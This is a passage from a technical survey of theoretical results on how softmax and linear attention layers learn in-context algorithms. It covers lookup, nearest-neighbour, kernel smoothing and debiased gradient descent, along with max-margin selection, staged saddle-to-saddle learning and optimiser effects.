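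In the balanced case, all features are about equally common. Huang and colleagues proved that with learning rate $\eta$ and sufficiently long prompts, the loss comes within $\epsilon$ of its minimum after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{K^2\log K}{\eta} + \frac{K\log(K\epsilon^{-1/2})}{\eta\,\epsilon}\right)$$

steps. The two terms are the two phases of the toy case with $n = K$ and $\delta^2 = \epsilon$, each multiplied by another factor of about $K$ because a given feature is the query in only one prompt out of $K$.

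In the imbalanced case, $v_1$ makes up a constant share of the inputs and each other feature only about $1/K$. Queries with the common feature converge quickly. For a query with a rare feature, training must first reduce the attention on $v_1$. Huang and colleagues ran an experiment with three features whose frequencies were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the query is $v_2$ and the prompt is long, attention starts out in proportion to frequency. By their gradient formulas, the score of $v_1$ then falls at a rate of 0.192, while the score of $v_2$, which matches the query, rises at only 0.146. The score of $v_3$, which is irrelevant to the query, also rises at first, at 0.046. In the experiment, attention on $v_3$ increased early in training and later died away.

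With many features, the initial gap is much larger, and the proof has four phases. In the first, the score of $v_1$ falls to about $-\frac{1}{2}\log K$ while everything else barely changes. By the second, the attention on $v_1$ is so low that lowering its score further barely reduces the loss, and the matching score becomes the fastest-changing weight. In the third, the matching score rises to $\log K$. The fourth resembles the end of the toy case.

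At the end of training, the layer puts almost all its attention on examples identical to the query and returns their label. Huang and colleagues point out that this works for task vectors outside the training distribution. It also works for any other function, linear or not, because the layer never combines labels from different features. The layer solves the regression task by lookup, so if the prompt contains no example with the query's feature, it has no matching label to look up, even when a linear rule would determine the answer.

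Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, extended the result to Lipschitz functions, whose slope is bounded, provided that they don't take nearly the same value on every feature. The features must be well separated but no longer have to be orthogonal. The bound on the slope affects how long training takes, but the layer still ends up attending to examples that match the query, as expected of a lookup. The proof requires prompts with on the order of $K^3$ examples, so a dictionary of 100 features would require roughly a million.

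Inputs from a continuous distribution never match exactly, so the natural counterpart of a lookup is the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest example. In *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient descent can find this rule. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere, the labels can be random signs independent of the inputs, and the target is the label of the example nearest to the query. They freeze the values and start the key-query matrix at zero, except for one large negative entry that stops the query from attending to its own empty label.

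Because the data distribution is unchanged by rotation, the trained block of the key-query matrix remains a multiple of the identity. Two numbers therefore describe training, this multiple and the entry that masks the query. Li, Cao and colleagues proved that the loss tends to zero. This requires the multiple to grow without limit, so that the softmax selects the example with the largest inner product with the query, which on a sphere is also the nearest example.

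They also proved that the trained layer stays close to the nearest-neighbour rule on other distributions over the sphere, as long as queries rarely lie near a boundary where the nearest neighbour's label changes. The equivalence does not hold off the sphere. For the query $(1, 0)$, the layer would give more weight to the example $(3, 3)$ than to an exact copy of the query, because their inner products with the query are 3 and 1.

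The training target here is the output of the nearest-neighbour rule, so the theorem shows that training can find an algorithm when given its answers. This is a weaker form of discovery than the lookup of Huang and colleagues, where the regression target did not involve matching.

### Averaging over many examples

Attention does not always concentrate. In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) returned to Gaussian inputs and added label noise. Their layer sums the outputs of several heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism with separate weights. Each example has several labels. After a fixed rotation, each label depends on its own block of input coordinates, so a prompt contains several independent regression tasks. The layer has at least as many heads as tasks, and the number of examples $N$ is large and proportional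 to the dimension.

Gradient flow on the population loss trains the key, query, value and output matrices as separate parameters, but the proof assumes that each head's matrices start aligned with the rotation that separates the tasks. It also assumes that for every task, one head starts with a clearly larger output weight than the others. Gradient flow preserves the alignment, which reduces the matrices to a few numbers per head and task.

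The proof divides training into three phases. During a warm-up, the head with the initial advantage on a task slowly extends it. Its weights then grow rapidly and the loss drops, and finally the weights settle. Each task ends up with one dominant head, the one that had the initial advantage. The theorem covers a long but finite stretch of training, because the approximation errors accumulate and the proof can't bound them indefinitely.

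The weights settle at a finite size because of a trade-off between signal and noise. Consider one head and one task in $d$ dimensions. Let the key-query matrix be $\omega I$, and let $b = d\omega^2$, which is the typical variance of the scores within a prompt. Sharper attention follows the query more closely but averages over fewer examples, effectively about $N/e^b$ of them. With the best output weight, the error as a fraction of that from always predicting zero is

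$$\frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \phi\,\frac{d}{N}\cdot\frac{e^b}{b}$$

where $\phi$ is 1 plus the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. The error is smallest at $b = 1$, so $\omega = 1/\sqrt{d}$, and this is where gradient flow takes the dominant head. With 100 examples, $b = 1$ averages over about 37 of them, while $b = 3$ would leave only 5.

The resulting algorithm is kernel smoothing with the softmax's exponential weights. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference from Huang and colleagues' result to the data. With an orthogonal dictionary and no noise, the layer does not need to average, but with noisy labels, concentrating on a few tokens is suboptimal.

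This kind of kernel smoothing is not a particularly good way to do linear regression. With $d/N = 0.3$ and no noise, the formula gives an error of 45%, while one gradient step in linear attention would give 23%. The difference comes entirely from the factor $e^b/b$, which is at least $e$.

A second head can remove that factor. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train multi-head softmax layers on a single regression task, starting from ordinary random weights. In every head, the relevant part of the key-query matrix became a multiple of the identity, $\omega I$, and the output depended on the labels through a single number $\mu$ with the same sign as $\omega$. These signs were positive in some heads and negative in others. All active heads had nearly the same $|\omega|$, and their values of $\mu$ summed to about zero. Occasionally a head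 became inactive, with both $\omega$ and $\mu$ near zero.

Take one positive head with weights $(\gamma, \mu)$ and one negative head with $(-\gamma, -\mu)$. When $\gamma$ is small, their attention weights on example $i$ are about

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \gamma(x_i - \bar{x})^\top x_{\text{query}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{N}\left(1 - \gamma(x_i - \bar{x})^\top x_{\text{query}}\right)$$

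where $\bar{x}$ is the average input in the prompt. Subtracting one head from the other cancels the constant part and leaves

$$\hat{y} \approx \frac{2\mu\gamma}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i - \bar{x})^\top x_{\text{query}}$$

This is one step of gradient descent on centred inputs, which He and colleagues call debiased gradient descent. The centring comes from the softmax, whose weights must sum to one. Because of the centring, adding a constant to every label leaves the prediction unchanged, so these two heads cannot learn an intercept from the prompt.

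Adding a second head changes $e^b/b$ in the error formula to $\sinh(b)/b$, which tends to 1 as $b$ shrinks. The error is therefore lowest when the scores are as small as possible and the output weights are large enough to compensate. In a trained two-head model with $d = 5$, $N = 40$ and noise variance 0.1, $\gamma$ was about 0.13 and $\mu$ about 3.5. This gives a learning rate $2\mu\gamma$ of 0.91, compared with a theoretical value of 0.88. A single head trained on the same data had $\omega \approx 0.52$, close to $1/\sqrt{5}$, and a higher error.

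The evidence for this algorithm is strong, but it does not include a proof of convergence from random weights. He and colleagues observed the weight pattern in experiments, assumed it in the analysis, and studied gradient descent on an approximation to the loss that is accurate for long prompts and small scores. In that approximation, low-order terms of the gradient make the signs match and the output weights cancel, and higher-order terms then equalise the sizes of the scores. The loss is nearly flat as $\gamma$ approaches zero, so the value of $\gamma$ that training reaches depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

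The theorem of Chen and colleagues covers two heads and one task, but a single head takes over because of how the weights are initialized. The key and query weights start equal, as do the value and output weights, and gradient flow keeps them equal. Each $\omega$ and each $\mu$ is therefore a square and can't become negative, so a negative head can't form. This initialization makes the proof tractable, but it rules out the better algorithm that ordinary training finds.

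| Work | Data | Start and training | Attention in the limit | Learned algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (2024) | Orthonormal dictionary, noiseless linear labels | Key-query matrix at zero, fixed value weight, gradient descent | All on examples that match the query | Lookup |
| Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) | Uniform on a sphere, nearest neighbour's label as target | Zero apart from a mask on the query, frozen values, gradient descent | All on the nearest example | One-nearest-neighbour |
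| Chen and colleagues (2024) | Gaussian inputs, several noisy linear tasks | Small aligned weights with a favoured head per task, gradient flow | Spread out, score variance 1 for each task | Kernel smoothing, one head per task |
| He and colleagues (2025) | Gaussian inputs, one noisy linear task | Random weights in experiments, small patterned weights in the analysis | Nearly uniform, with heads of opposite sign | One gradient step on centred inputs |

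### When only the direction converges

Language models and classifiers train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This loss is positive for every finite output. Once a model classifies all its training data correctly, it can usually reduce the loss further by scaling up its weights, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction, $\theta/\|\theta\|$, may still converge. For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes.

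Tarzanagh and colleagues proved an analogue for attention in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023). In their basic model, a trainable vector $p$ gives token $t$ the score $k_t^\top p$, where $k_t$ is the token's key, and a fixed output vector determines how much each token would help with the correct label. Call the most helpful token in a prompt the optimal one. The maximum-margin problem is then

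$$\min_p \|p\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p^\top(k_{\text{opt}} - k_t) \geq 1$$

for every other token $t$ in every training prompt. It has the same form as the problem for a support vector machine, but it separates good tokens from bad ones within each prompt, where an ordinary classifier separates the prompts themselves. Gradient descent on $p$ converges in direction to a solution of this kind.

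Suppose the optimal token has the key $(1, 2)$ and two equally unhelpful tokens have the keys $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$. The constraints become $p_1 \geq 1$ and $2p_2 \geq 1$, so the shortest solution is $(1, \frac{1}{2})$. Along this direction, the optimal token's attention score exceeds both of the others by the same amount. Training approaches this direction because the unhelpful token with the smaller score gap receives more of the remaining attention and therefore dominates the gradient. If the two gaps become unequal, the smaller one grows faster until they are nearly equal.

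The proof compares the descent direction's component along the maximum-margin solution with its component along the current $p$. Once $p$ is long enough, the component along $p$ can exceed the other by only a tiny fraction, so $p$ can keep growing only in the direction of the maximum-margin solution.

This result needs neither Gaussian inputs nor an orthogonal dictionary, which is its main advantage over the phase proofs. But in general the selected tokens are only locally optimal, so the starting weights can decide which tokens are selected. The theorem identifies the tokens that attention selects on a fixed training set as training time goes to infinity. Inferring an algorithm for new prompts from this requires further assumptions about the data.

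### Which layer learns faster

If the values are fixed, the token that attention should select is known in advance, but in practice the values train too, and the right token depends on their current state. *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses next-token prediction with one attention layer followed by an output layer, called the decoder. It assumes long sequences, no positional encodings, and an output layer that learns much faster than the attention. The output layer can then adapt to the current attention before the attention changes much, so the coupled equations for the two layers can be analysed separately.

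Under these assumptions, attention starts uniform. During the scan, it moves from common tokens, which appear before many different next tokens, to distinct tokens, which appear before only one. In sentences such as "cat sat on the mat" and "dog sat on the rug", "sat" and "on" are common, while "cat" and "dog" are distinct. Among the distinct tokens, attention decreases first for those that rarely occur with the query token. During the snap, growth slows sharply before any single token takes all the attention, leaving an almost fixed mixture of tokens. The learning rates of the two layers determine when this happens.

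The speed assumption therefore affects the result as well as the difficulty of the proof. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) varied the ratio on data adapted from Tian and colleagues, with four classes of sequence and ten distinct tokens for each. All their models reached a loss of nearly zero, some with most of their attention on distinct tokens and others with little. Raising the learning rate of the key and query weights sharpened the attention without reducing accuracy.

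To find out why, Vashisht and Ramaswamy froze the attention at different levels and trained only the value and output weights. When these were separate matrices, the loss fell close to zero with only 20% of the attention on distinct tokens. Raising that share beyond 40% hardly reduced the loss further, so joint training puts little pressure on the attention to sharpen past that point. With a single merged matrix, the output learned more slowly, and the pressure to sharpen persisted over a much wider range. Merging matrices, a standard simplification in these proofs, can therefore change which attention pattern training produces, even when the model's predictions stay the same.

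*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) studies a task in which attention cannot learn until the output has, so it is realistic to assume there that the output learns first. The model reads a word of any length over an alphabet of $d$ symbols and decides whether it contains a particular symbol $s$. A single attention head feeds a linear output with one weight per symbol.

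Uniform attention can't solve this, because a single $s$ in a word of length $m$ gets only $1/m$ of the attention, so the output weight would have to grow with $m$. The head therefore has to focus on $s$. But if all output weights are zero, the prediction is the same whatever the attention scores are, and the gradient for those scores is zero. The output weights have to distinguish $s$ from other symbols before the attention scores can start to change.

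Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that training only the attention or only the output fails for at least one choice of $s$, whatever fixed weights the other part has. Starting from uniform attention, taking one gradient step on the attention scores and then fully training the output also fails. Training provably works when it takes one step on the output, then one step on the attention, and then trains the output further. When ordinary gradient descent trained both parts together, the output weight for $s$ also separated from the others before the attention did.

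This supports the ordering in *Scan and Snap*, though not its stronger assumption that the output is always close to fully adapted. It also shows why Huang and colleagues could freeze the value weight. The labels in their prompts already contain the answer, so from the first training step attention has something to select.

### Concentration without a reason

Joint training can also sharpen attention when the task doesn't require it. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, reduced an attention head to a trainable value vector $v_j$ and a trainable score for each of $p$ tokens. The output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by the softmax $\sigma_j$ of the scores, and the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) is lower when the output points along a fixed direction $\beta$. Uniform attention could reduce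 this loss to zero just as well as any other pattern.

Let $q_j = \beta^\top v_j$ measure how useful token $j$'s value currently is, and scale $\beta$ to length 1. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dq_j}{dt} = g\,\sigma_j, \qquad \frac{ds_j}{dt} = g\,\sigma_j\,(q_j - \bar{q})$$

where $s_j$ is the score, $\bar{q}$ is the attention-weighted average of the $q_j$, and $g$ is a positive factor that shrinks as the loss falls. A token with a slightly more useful value gains attention, and more attention makes its value improve faster. Starting from uniform attention, Varre and colleagues proved that the order of the tokens never changes and that all the attention ends up on the token that was ahead at the start. In a randomly initialised model, chance determines which token that is.

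A high attention weight does not by itself show that a token is important. A head may focus on a token because it matters, as in the max-margin results, or because it had a small initial advantage. Varre and colleagues suggest the effect helps explain attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in the text, that attract a large share of attention without any obvious need. In a copying task, a sink appeared in their transformer with softmax attention but not in versions with linear or sigmoid attention.

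Their theorem guarantees only very slow concentration, because the bound improves with the logarithm of training time. It also doesn't apply to every model that trains scores and values together. In Chen and colleagues' model, which trains both, attention remains spread out. The results probably differ because concentrating attention has no downside in the reduced model, where each token has its own adjustable value. In noisy regression, the labels come from the prompt, so relying on a single label means accepting its noise.

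### How fast softmax training converges

The toy loss fell like $1/(4t)$ because perfect attention requires infinite scores. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, found the same dependence on time for a whole family of tasks. The labels come from a teacher model of the form

$$f^*(X) = \sigma(V^* X S^*)$$

in which $V^*$ is a fixed matrix, each column of $S^*$ averages $K$ chosen positions of the input, and $\sigma$ is the identity or a ReLU-type function. The family includes convolution with average pooling, graph convolution on networks where every node has the same number of neighbours, and averaging the tokens at certain fixed positions.

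The student is a one-layer softmax transformer whose scores depend only on position and whose values depend only on content. On Gaussian inputs, gradient descent recovers both $V^*$ and $S^*$, and after $T$ steps the excess loss is of order $1/T$, with matching upper and lower bounds. The lower bound shows that training itself is slow, so the rate is not an artifact of a loose upper bound. The cause is presumably the same as in the toy case, since the attention on unwanted positions reaches zero only in the limit.

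Restricting attention to position is a large limitation because the student attends to the same places in every input, so it learns one fixed function and does no in-context learning. However, when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a layer with unrestricted attention on such a teacher, the weights that the restriction removes barely moved from their starting values.

A different optimiser can avoid the slow rate, at least on tasks that don't need perfect selection. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* considers regression with one fixed linear map, $y = \Phi x$ plus noise, where the Gaussian inputs themselves form the context. As the context grows, softmax attention again becomes linear in the query, and the loss becomes that of a matrix factorisation problem,

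$$L = L_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|AB^\top - X_\star\right\|_F^2$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are rescaled versions of the value and key-query matrices, and $X_\star$ is the part of the map that the skip connection doesn't supply. The rescaling removes the effect of unequal input variances, which greatly slowed convergence along some directions in the linear-attention proof.

The paper's algorithm, Hera, takes gradient steps on $A$ and $B$, which amounts to taking preconditioned steps on the original weights. For a variant, Hera-PSD, the excess error falls exponentially with the number of steps until it reaches a floor that shrinks roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The guarantee assumes small random starting weights and a symmetric positive definite $X_\star$. It also holds for several layers trained together, while most softmax proofs cover only one.

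In a forecasting experiment, Hera's test error was 98.1% lower than that of AdamW, a standard optimiser, after the same number of iterations. But the theorem applies to an algorithm designed to make the analysis work, and it does not establish what the same network would learn under plain gradient descent or AdamW. The learned function is fixed, as it is for the position-only student, so neither result identifies an algorithm that the layer runs on new tasks in its prompt.

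## Predicting when and in what order abilities appear

A convergence theorem describes the end of training, but a network stopped early may run a different algorithm. Analyzing the whole course of training can show which algorithm that is and roughly when the next one replaces it. Zhang, Singh, Latham and Saxe found that two versions of the same linear attention layer end at the same predictor, but the ability to learn from the prompt appears all at once in one version and in stages in the other.

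### Why the loss stalls and then drops

With small initial weights, a layer with a merged key-query matrix starts near the saddle at zero, where its value weight and key-query weights grow exponentially, as in the one-dimensional example. The loss depends on the product of these weights, so if both grow from 0.001 to 0.01, the product rises by only about 0.0001 and the loss hardly moves. The growth from 0.01 to 0.1 takes as long and still changes the loss little. The loss falls almost entirely during the next tenfold increase. It can therefore drop suddenly without a sudden change in the weights.

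Zhang gave the merged layer several heads, each with its own value weight $u_h$ and key-query matrix $V_h$:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_h u_h\, g^\top V_h\, x_{\text{query}}$$

where $g$ is again the average of $y_i x_i$ over the prompt. This prediction is linear in the $d^2$ products of an entry of $g$ with an entry of $x_{\text{query}}$. The layer therefore trains exactly like a two-layer linear network with those products as inputs, which theorists already understood well. Gradient flow can come to rest at only two predictors: zero, which is a saddle, and the global minimum $g^\top\Gamma^{-1}x_{\text{query}}$. From small weights of size $w_0$, the plateau lasts for about

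$$\frac{\ln(1/w_0)}{\|\Lambda^2\|_F}$$

and then the loss drops once. If all inputs have equal variance, the whole path is the logistic curve of the one-dimensional case, sped up by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Extra heads add no extra stages, because a conservation law makes their key-query matrices nearly parallel.

On the plateau, each $V_h$ lines up with $\Lambda^2$, which favours high-variance directions. During the drop, it rotates towards $\Gamma^{-1}$, which favours low-variance directions. For long prompts and variances of 1 and 0.5, the ratio of the high-variance entry to the low-variance entry goes from 4:1 to 1:2.

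### One principal component at a time

With separate key and query matrices, the simplest kind of head has one key vector $k_h$ and one query vector $q_h$:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_h u_h\,(g^\top k_h)(q_h^\top x_{\text{query}})$$

With at least $d$ heads, this layer can represent everything the merged one can. But gradient flow now has fixed points corresponding to $2^d$ different predictors, one for each subset of the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$ (1,024 for ten input dimensions).

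From small initial weights, training visits only $d+1$ of them, adding eigenvectors in order of decreasing variance. After $m$ drops the layer computes

$$\hat{y} = g^\top\left(\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{1}{\gamma_i}\, e_i e_i^\top\right)x_{\text{query}}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_{i=1}^d \lambda_i - \sum_{i=1}^m \frac{\lambda_i^2}{\gamma_i}\right)$$

where $e_i$ is the eigenvector with variance $\lambda_i$, and $\gamma_i$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of $\Gamma$. For long prompts this is principal component regression, which fits a linear model using only the $m$ directions in which the inputs vary most. A layer stopped on its third plateau knows how to use two directions of the input and ignores the others, however many examples the prompt contains.

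Zhang trained four heads on four-dimensional inputs with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss fell in four steps, with plateaus at the predicted heights, and at each step the key and query of one head aligned with a new eigenvector.

The order "largest variance first" depends on the task distribution, which here has equal variance in every direction. If the task variance along $e_i$ were $b_i$, the gradient near zero would scale with $b_i\lambda_i^2$ instead of $\lambda_i^2$, and the model could learn a direction with low input variance first.

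### The scalar equation and two worked times

Suppose one head has its key and query along $e_i$, with lengths $k$ and $q$, and no other head uses that direction. Only the product $c = ukq$ matters, and the part of the loss that depends on it is $\frac{1}{2}\gamma_i\lambda_i^2c^2 - \lambda_i^2c$. Gradient flow then gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \lambda_i^2\,(1 - \gamma_i c)\,kq$$

with matching equations for $k$ and $q$. The differences between $u^2$, $k^2$ and $q^2$ never change, so if all three start tiny they stay nearly equal in size. Setting $k = q = u$ leaves one equation:

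$$\frac{du}{dt} = \lambda_i^2 u^2\left(1 - \gamma_i u^3\right)$$

While $u$ is small the last bracket is close to 1, and the solution is $u(t) = 1/(1/u_0 - \lambda_i^2 t)$. The head escapes at about

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\lambda_i^2 u_0}$$

For two directions with variances 1 and 0.5, very long prompts (so $\gamma_i = \lambda_i$), and one head aligned with each direction at $u_0 = 0.01$, the formula predicts escapes at $t = 100$ and $t = 400$. In the solution of the full equation, the coefficient $c$ reaches half its final value at $t = 99$ for the high-variance direction and $t = 397$ for the other. The loss stays near 0.75 until the first escape, drops to 0.25, stays there until the second, and then drops to zero. Each drop is short compared with the plateau before it. The coefficient takes about 2 units of time to go from 10% to 90% of its final value in the high-variance direction and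 about 6 in the other.

The merged layer, starting at the same scale, leaves its first plateau at about $t = 4.5$ and has no second one, because both directions share the value weight $u$. As soon as the high-variance direction has made $u$ large, the low-variance entry of $V$ starts to grow, and it reaches half its target by about $t = 8$. Separate heads share no weights, so each has to escape from zero by itself. They also escape more slowly, because a product of three small weights has a flatter saddle than a product of two.

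The scalar equation doesn't guarantee the order. If the head aligned with the low-variance direction started at 0.05 and the other at 0.01, the low-variance direction would be learned first, at $t = 80$. Random initial weights make this unlikely because they give every head a small component along every eigenvector. During the plateau, the component along the unlearned direction with the largest variance grows by the largest factor, and the smaller the initial weights, the better aligned a head is when it leaves the plateau. Zhang assumes perfect alignment to derive the scalar equation, so it is a well-supported approximation, not a theorem. Its solutions closely match the simulated value weights. It predicts the order better than the times, since each later drop depends on the small weights remaining in the unused heads, and the timing varies more between random seeds as training goes on.

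In practice, the keys and queries of an attention head have many entries. If each head has $R$ key-query pairs, all $R$ share a value weight, so once one pair has escaped, the rest follow quickly. With eight input dimensions, Zhang saw clear plateaus in the loss before the first, third, fifth and seventh components for $R = 2$, and only before the first and fifth for $R = 4$. Larger initial weights shorten every plateau, and at the largest scale tested the loss decayed exponentially. With the softmax restored, the loss still dropped once for merged matrices and several times for separate ones, but nobody has derived this experimental result.

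### How general are the stages?

Merging the key and query matrices does not always produce a single drop. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, solved a merged model whose labels are vectors, $y = Wx$. They assumed that every task matrix $W$ has the same eigenvectors as the input covariance, so that tasks differ only in how much they stretch each of these directions. The trained matrices start out diagonal in that basis too. Every direction then has its own value weight and its own key-query weight, and their product $a_i$ follows

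$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = 2\lambda_i^2 a_i(1 - \gamma_i a_i)$$

up to a rescaling of time. This is a separate logistic curve for each direction, with a waiting time proportional to $\ln(1/a_i(0))/\lambda_i^2$. The loss again falls in stages. What matters is whether the directions share a value weight, and in Zhang's merged layer they do because the label is a single number.

Mainali and Teixeira's solution is exact for that model, but because tasks share eigenvectors, a new task differs much less from earlier ones than it otherwise could. They also compare the model's loss curve with that of a transformer learning modular arithmetic, which generalised long after it had fitted its training data (a delay known as grokking). The curves are only qualitatively similar, and many mechanisms can produce a plateau followed by a drop.

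*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a more general argument. If a small network has trained until its gradient is zero, a larger network of the same type can copy its behaviour, for example by giving its extra heads zero weight, and the larger network's gradient is then also zero. Such points are usually saddles of the larger network's loss. Invariant manifolds connect them, and on these manifolds the larger network behaves like one with fewer heads. Training from small weights can therefore move from the best solution with one head to the best with two, and so on.

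These facts also hold for softmax attention. Zhang and colleagues give only heuristic arguments, for simple architectures, that training actually follows the connecting paths. They trace the stages to two causes. In linear networks, the timescales separate because some directions in the data have a stronger signal. In linear attention with separate keys and queries, they separate because the initial weights differ. For example, if two heads on the same direction of variance 1 start at 0.02 and 0.01, the larger one escapes at $t = 50$, when the smaller one has only reached 0.02. Under exponential growth, the smaller head would still have been half the size of the larger.

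*Focus and Dilution* finds a similar pattern in a model closer to language modelling, a one-layer softmax transformer with separate key and query matrices. The model is trained to predict the next token in random sequences with one common token and many rarer ones. After a plateau of length proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the initial weights, the embeddings and output weights reach a second saddle, at which the model predicts every token at its overall frequency. Only the attention weights are unstable there, and they grow exponentially and focus on the common token. The embeddings then adjust, which weakens this focus, and small differences between the rare tokens start the next cycle. The derivation assumes that the rare tokens are almost equally frequent, but the same cycles appeared in training on WikiText (real English text) and TinyStories (synthetic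 English text).

Softmax heads sometimes learn together at first instead of one at a time. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), all the heads initially move towards the average signal without specialising. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) also finds an early phase in which several heads jointly learn from one position, and its theorems require an ordering among the initial weights instead of vanishingly small ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says the link between head specialisation and saddle-to-saddle dynamics is not yet fully established in realistic transformers. It also warns against looking for one component behind each sharp drop in the loss, since gradual improvements in many heads can add up to a sudden change.

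### Changing the optimiser

All these waiting times come from small gradients near a saddle, so an optimiser whose step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient should avoid the delay. Muon is close to such an optimiser. Before each step, it pushes all the non-zero singular values of a weight matrix's update to about 1, so that weak and strong directions move equally fast. Dragutinović and colleagues analysed a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, on Zhang's layer with separate keys and queries.

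In that version, every head's weights grow linearly at the same rate until they reach their targets. The target for direction $i$ is $u = \gamma_i^{-1/3}$, so for long prompts the time to learn that direction is proportional to $\lambda_i^{-1/3}$. Directions with high variance are still learned first, but variance has less effect than under gradient flow. Halving the variance increases the learning time by 26%, whereas under gradient flow it quadruples the learning time.

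The table gives the time each coefficient takes to reach half its final value under each set of equations. All sets use the same two directions, with variances 1 and 0.5, long prompts and initial weights of about 0.01.

| Model and training | Variance 1 | Variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged key-query, one shared value weight, gradient flow | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Vector labels, one value weight per direction (Mainali and Teixeira), gradient flow | 4.6 | 19.8 |
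| Separate key and query, one head per direction (Zhang), gradient flow | 99 | 397 |
| The same separate heads, spectral gradient flow | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Spectral flow measures time in different units, so only the ratio in the last row is comparable with the others. Its theorem also assumes that there are as many heads as directions and that the initial weights are aligned with the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$. Dragutinović and colleagues used simulations for larger numbers of heads.

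Losing the stages can affect what the network finally learns. Dragutinović and colleagues trained two-layer softmax transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested them on steps of −2. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the transformer handled −2 almost as well as 2. With the Muon optimizer, it learned the trained steps but did poorly on −2. Presenting the data in a helpful order did not fix this, but making the weights learn in a set order helped, which is fairly direct evidence that the order in which the weights learn matters.

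Learning one thing at a time isn't always better. SGD's advantage on the digit-and-pixel images held only while the pixel was faint. When the pixel was bright enough, it became the dominant feature and SGD did worse. These experiments are small, and large language models don't train stably with plain SGD. But the results show that we can't predict the order of learning from the architecture and data alone.

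### Common associations before context

In a full transformer, different kinds of layers also learn at different speeds. A model can plausibly guess "the" after "John gave a book to" from the last word alone. If Mary appeared earlier in the sentence, her name may be a better guess, but finding it requires attention. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, built a synthetic version of this conflict. In it, a fixed trigger token is followed by the same generic token with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise by a target that changes from sequence to sequence.

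A two-layer transformer trained with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 65 ordinary tokens learned to predict the generic token within a few steps, and only later to find the target. With its second feed-forward layer removed after training, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98. The generic association was therefore stored mainly in that layer, and the attention had learned to avoid it.

Their explanation is that the feed-forward layer receives a stronger gradient than the attention layer. In a simplified model with one attention layer and a linear feed-forward layer, all trained weights start at zero, so the attention scores have no gradient at first. After one step with learning rate $\eta$, the preference for the generic token is about $\eta\alpha$ in the feed-forward layer and $\eta\alpha/n$ in the attention's value matrix, where $n$ is the number of ordinary tokens. For $\alpha = 0.5$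 and $n = 65$, these are $0.5\eta$ and about $0.008\eta$. The feed-forward layer receives the trigger directly, whereas untrained attention passes on an average over the whole sequence, in which each token has little weight. The value matrix also needs a number of training sequences proportional to $n$ before this signal stands out from the noise.

A further theorem covers the next stage, after the feed-forward layer has learned the generic token and the value matrix has taken a suitable form. A single step on the attention scores then favours positions just after the trigger and, among those, positions that hold the target over ones that hold the generic token.

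Chen and colleagues looked for the same order in Pythia-1B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout training. They used 100 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The untrained model had no preference. Between steps 10 and 1,000 it consistently predicted "the". After about 2,000 steps it began to prefer the correct name to both "the" and the other name. At step 14,000, replacing feed-forward matrices with low-rank approximations raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3.

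The three phases in Pythia are an empirical observation. The theorems don't predict how long each phase lasts, because they cover only individual gradient steps in the simplified model. Even if the attention and feed-forward layers learned equally fast, the model might learn to predict the right name later than "to the", because "to the" is extremely common in web text and choosing the name requires several attention heads to work together. The effect of compressing the feed-forward layers is better evidence than the timing that the two kinds of layers do different jobs.

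### When the amount of data drives the transition

The work discussed so far treats an ability as appearing at a certain time during training. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a transition driven by the number of training sequences $P$. The task is to copy the previous token, which is the first half of what an induction head does. The paper uses a Bayesian calculation that does not model the course of training. It starts with a prior distribution over the weights of one attention layer, conditions it on $P$ training sequences, and finds the most probable attention pattern.

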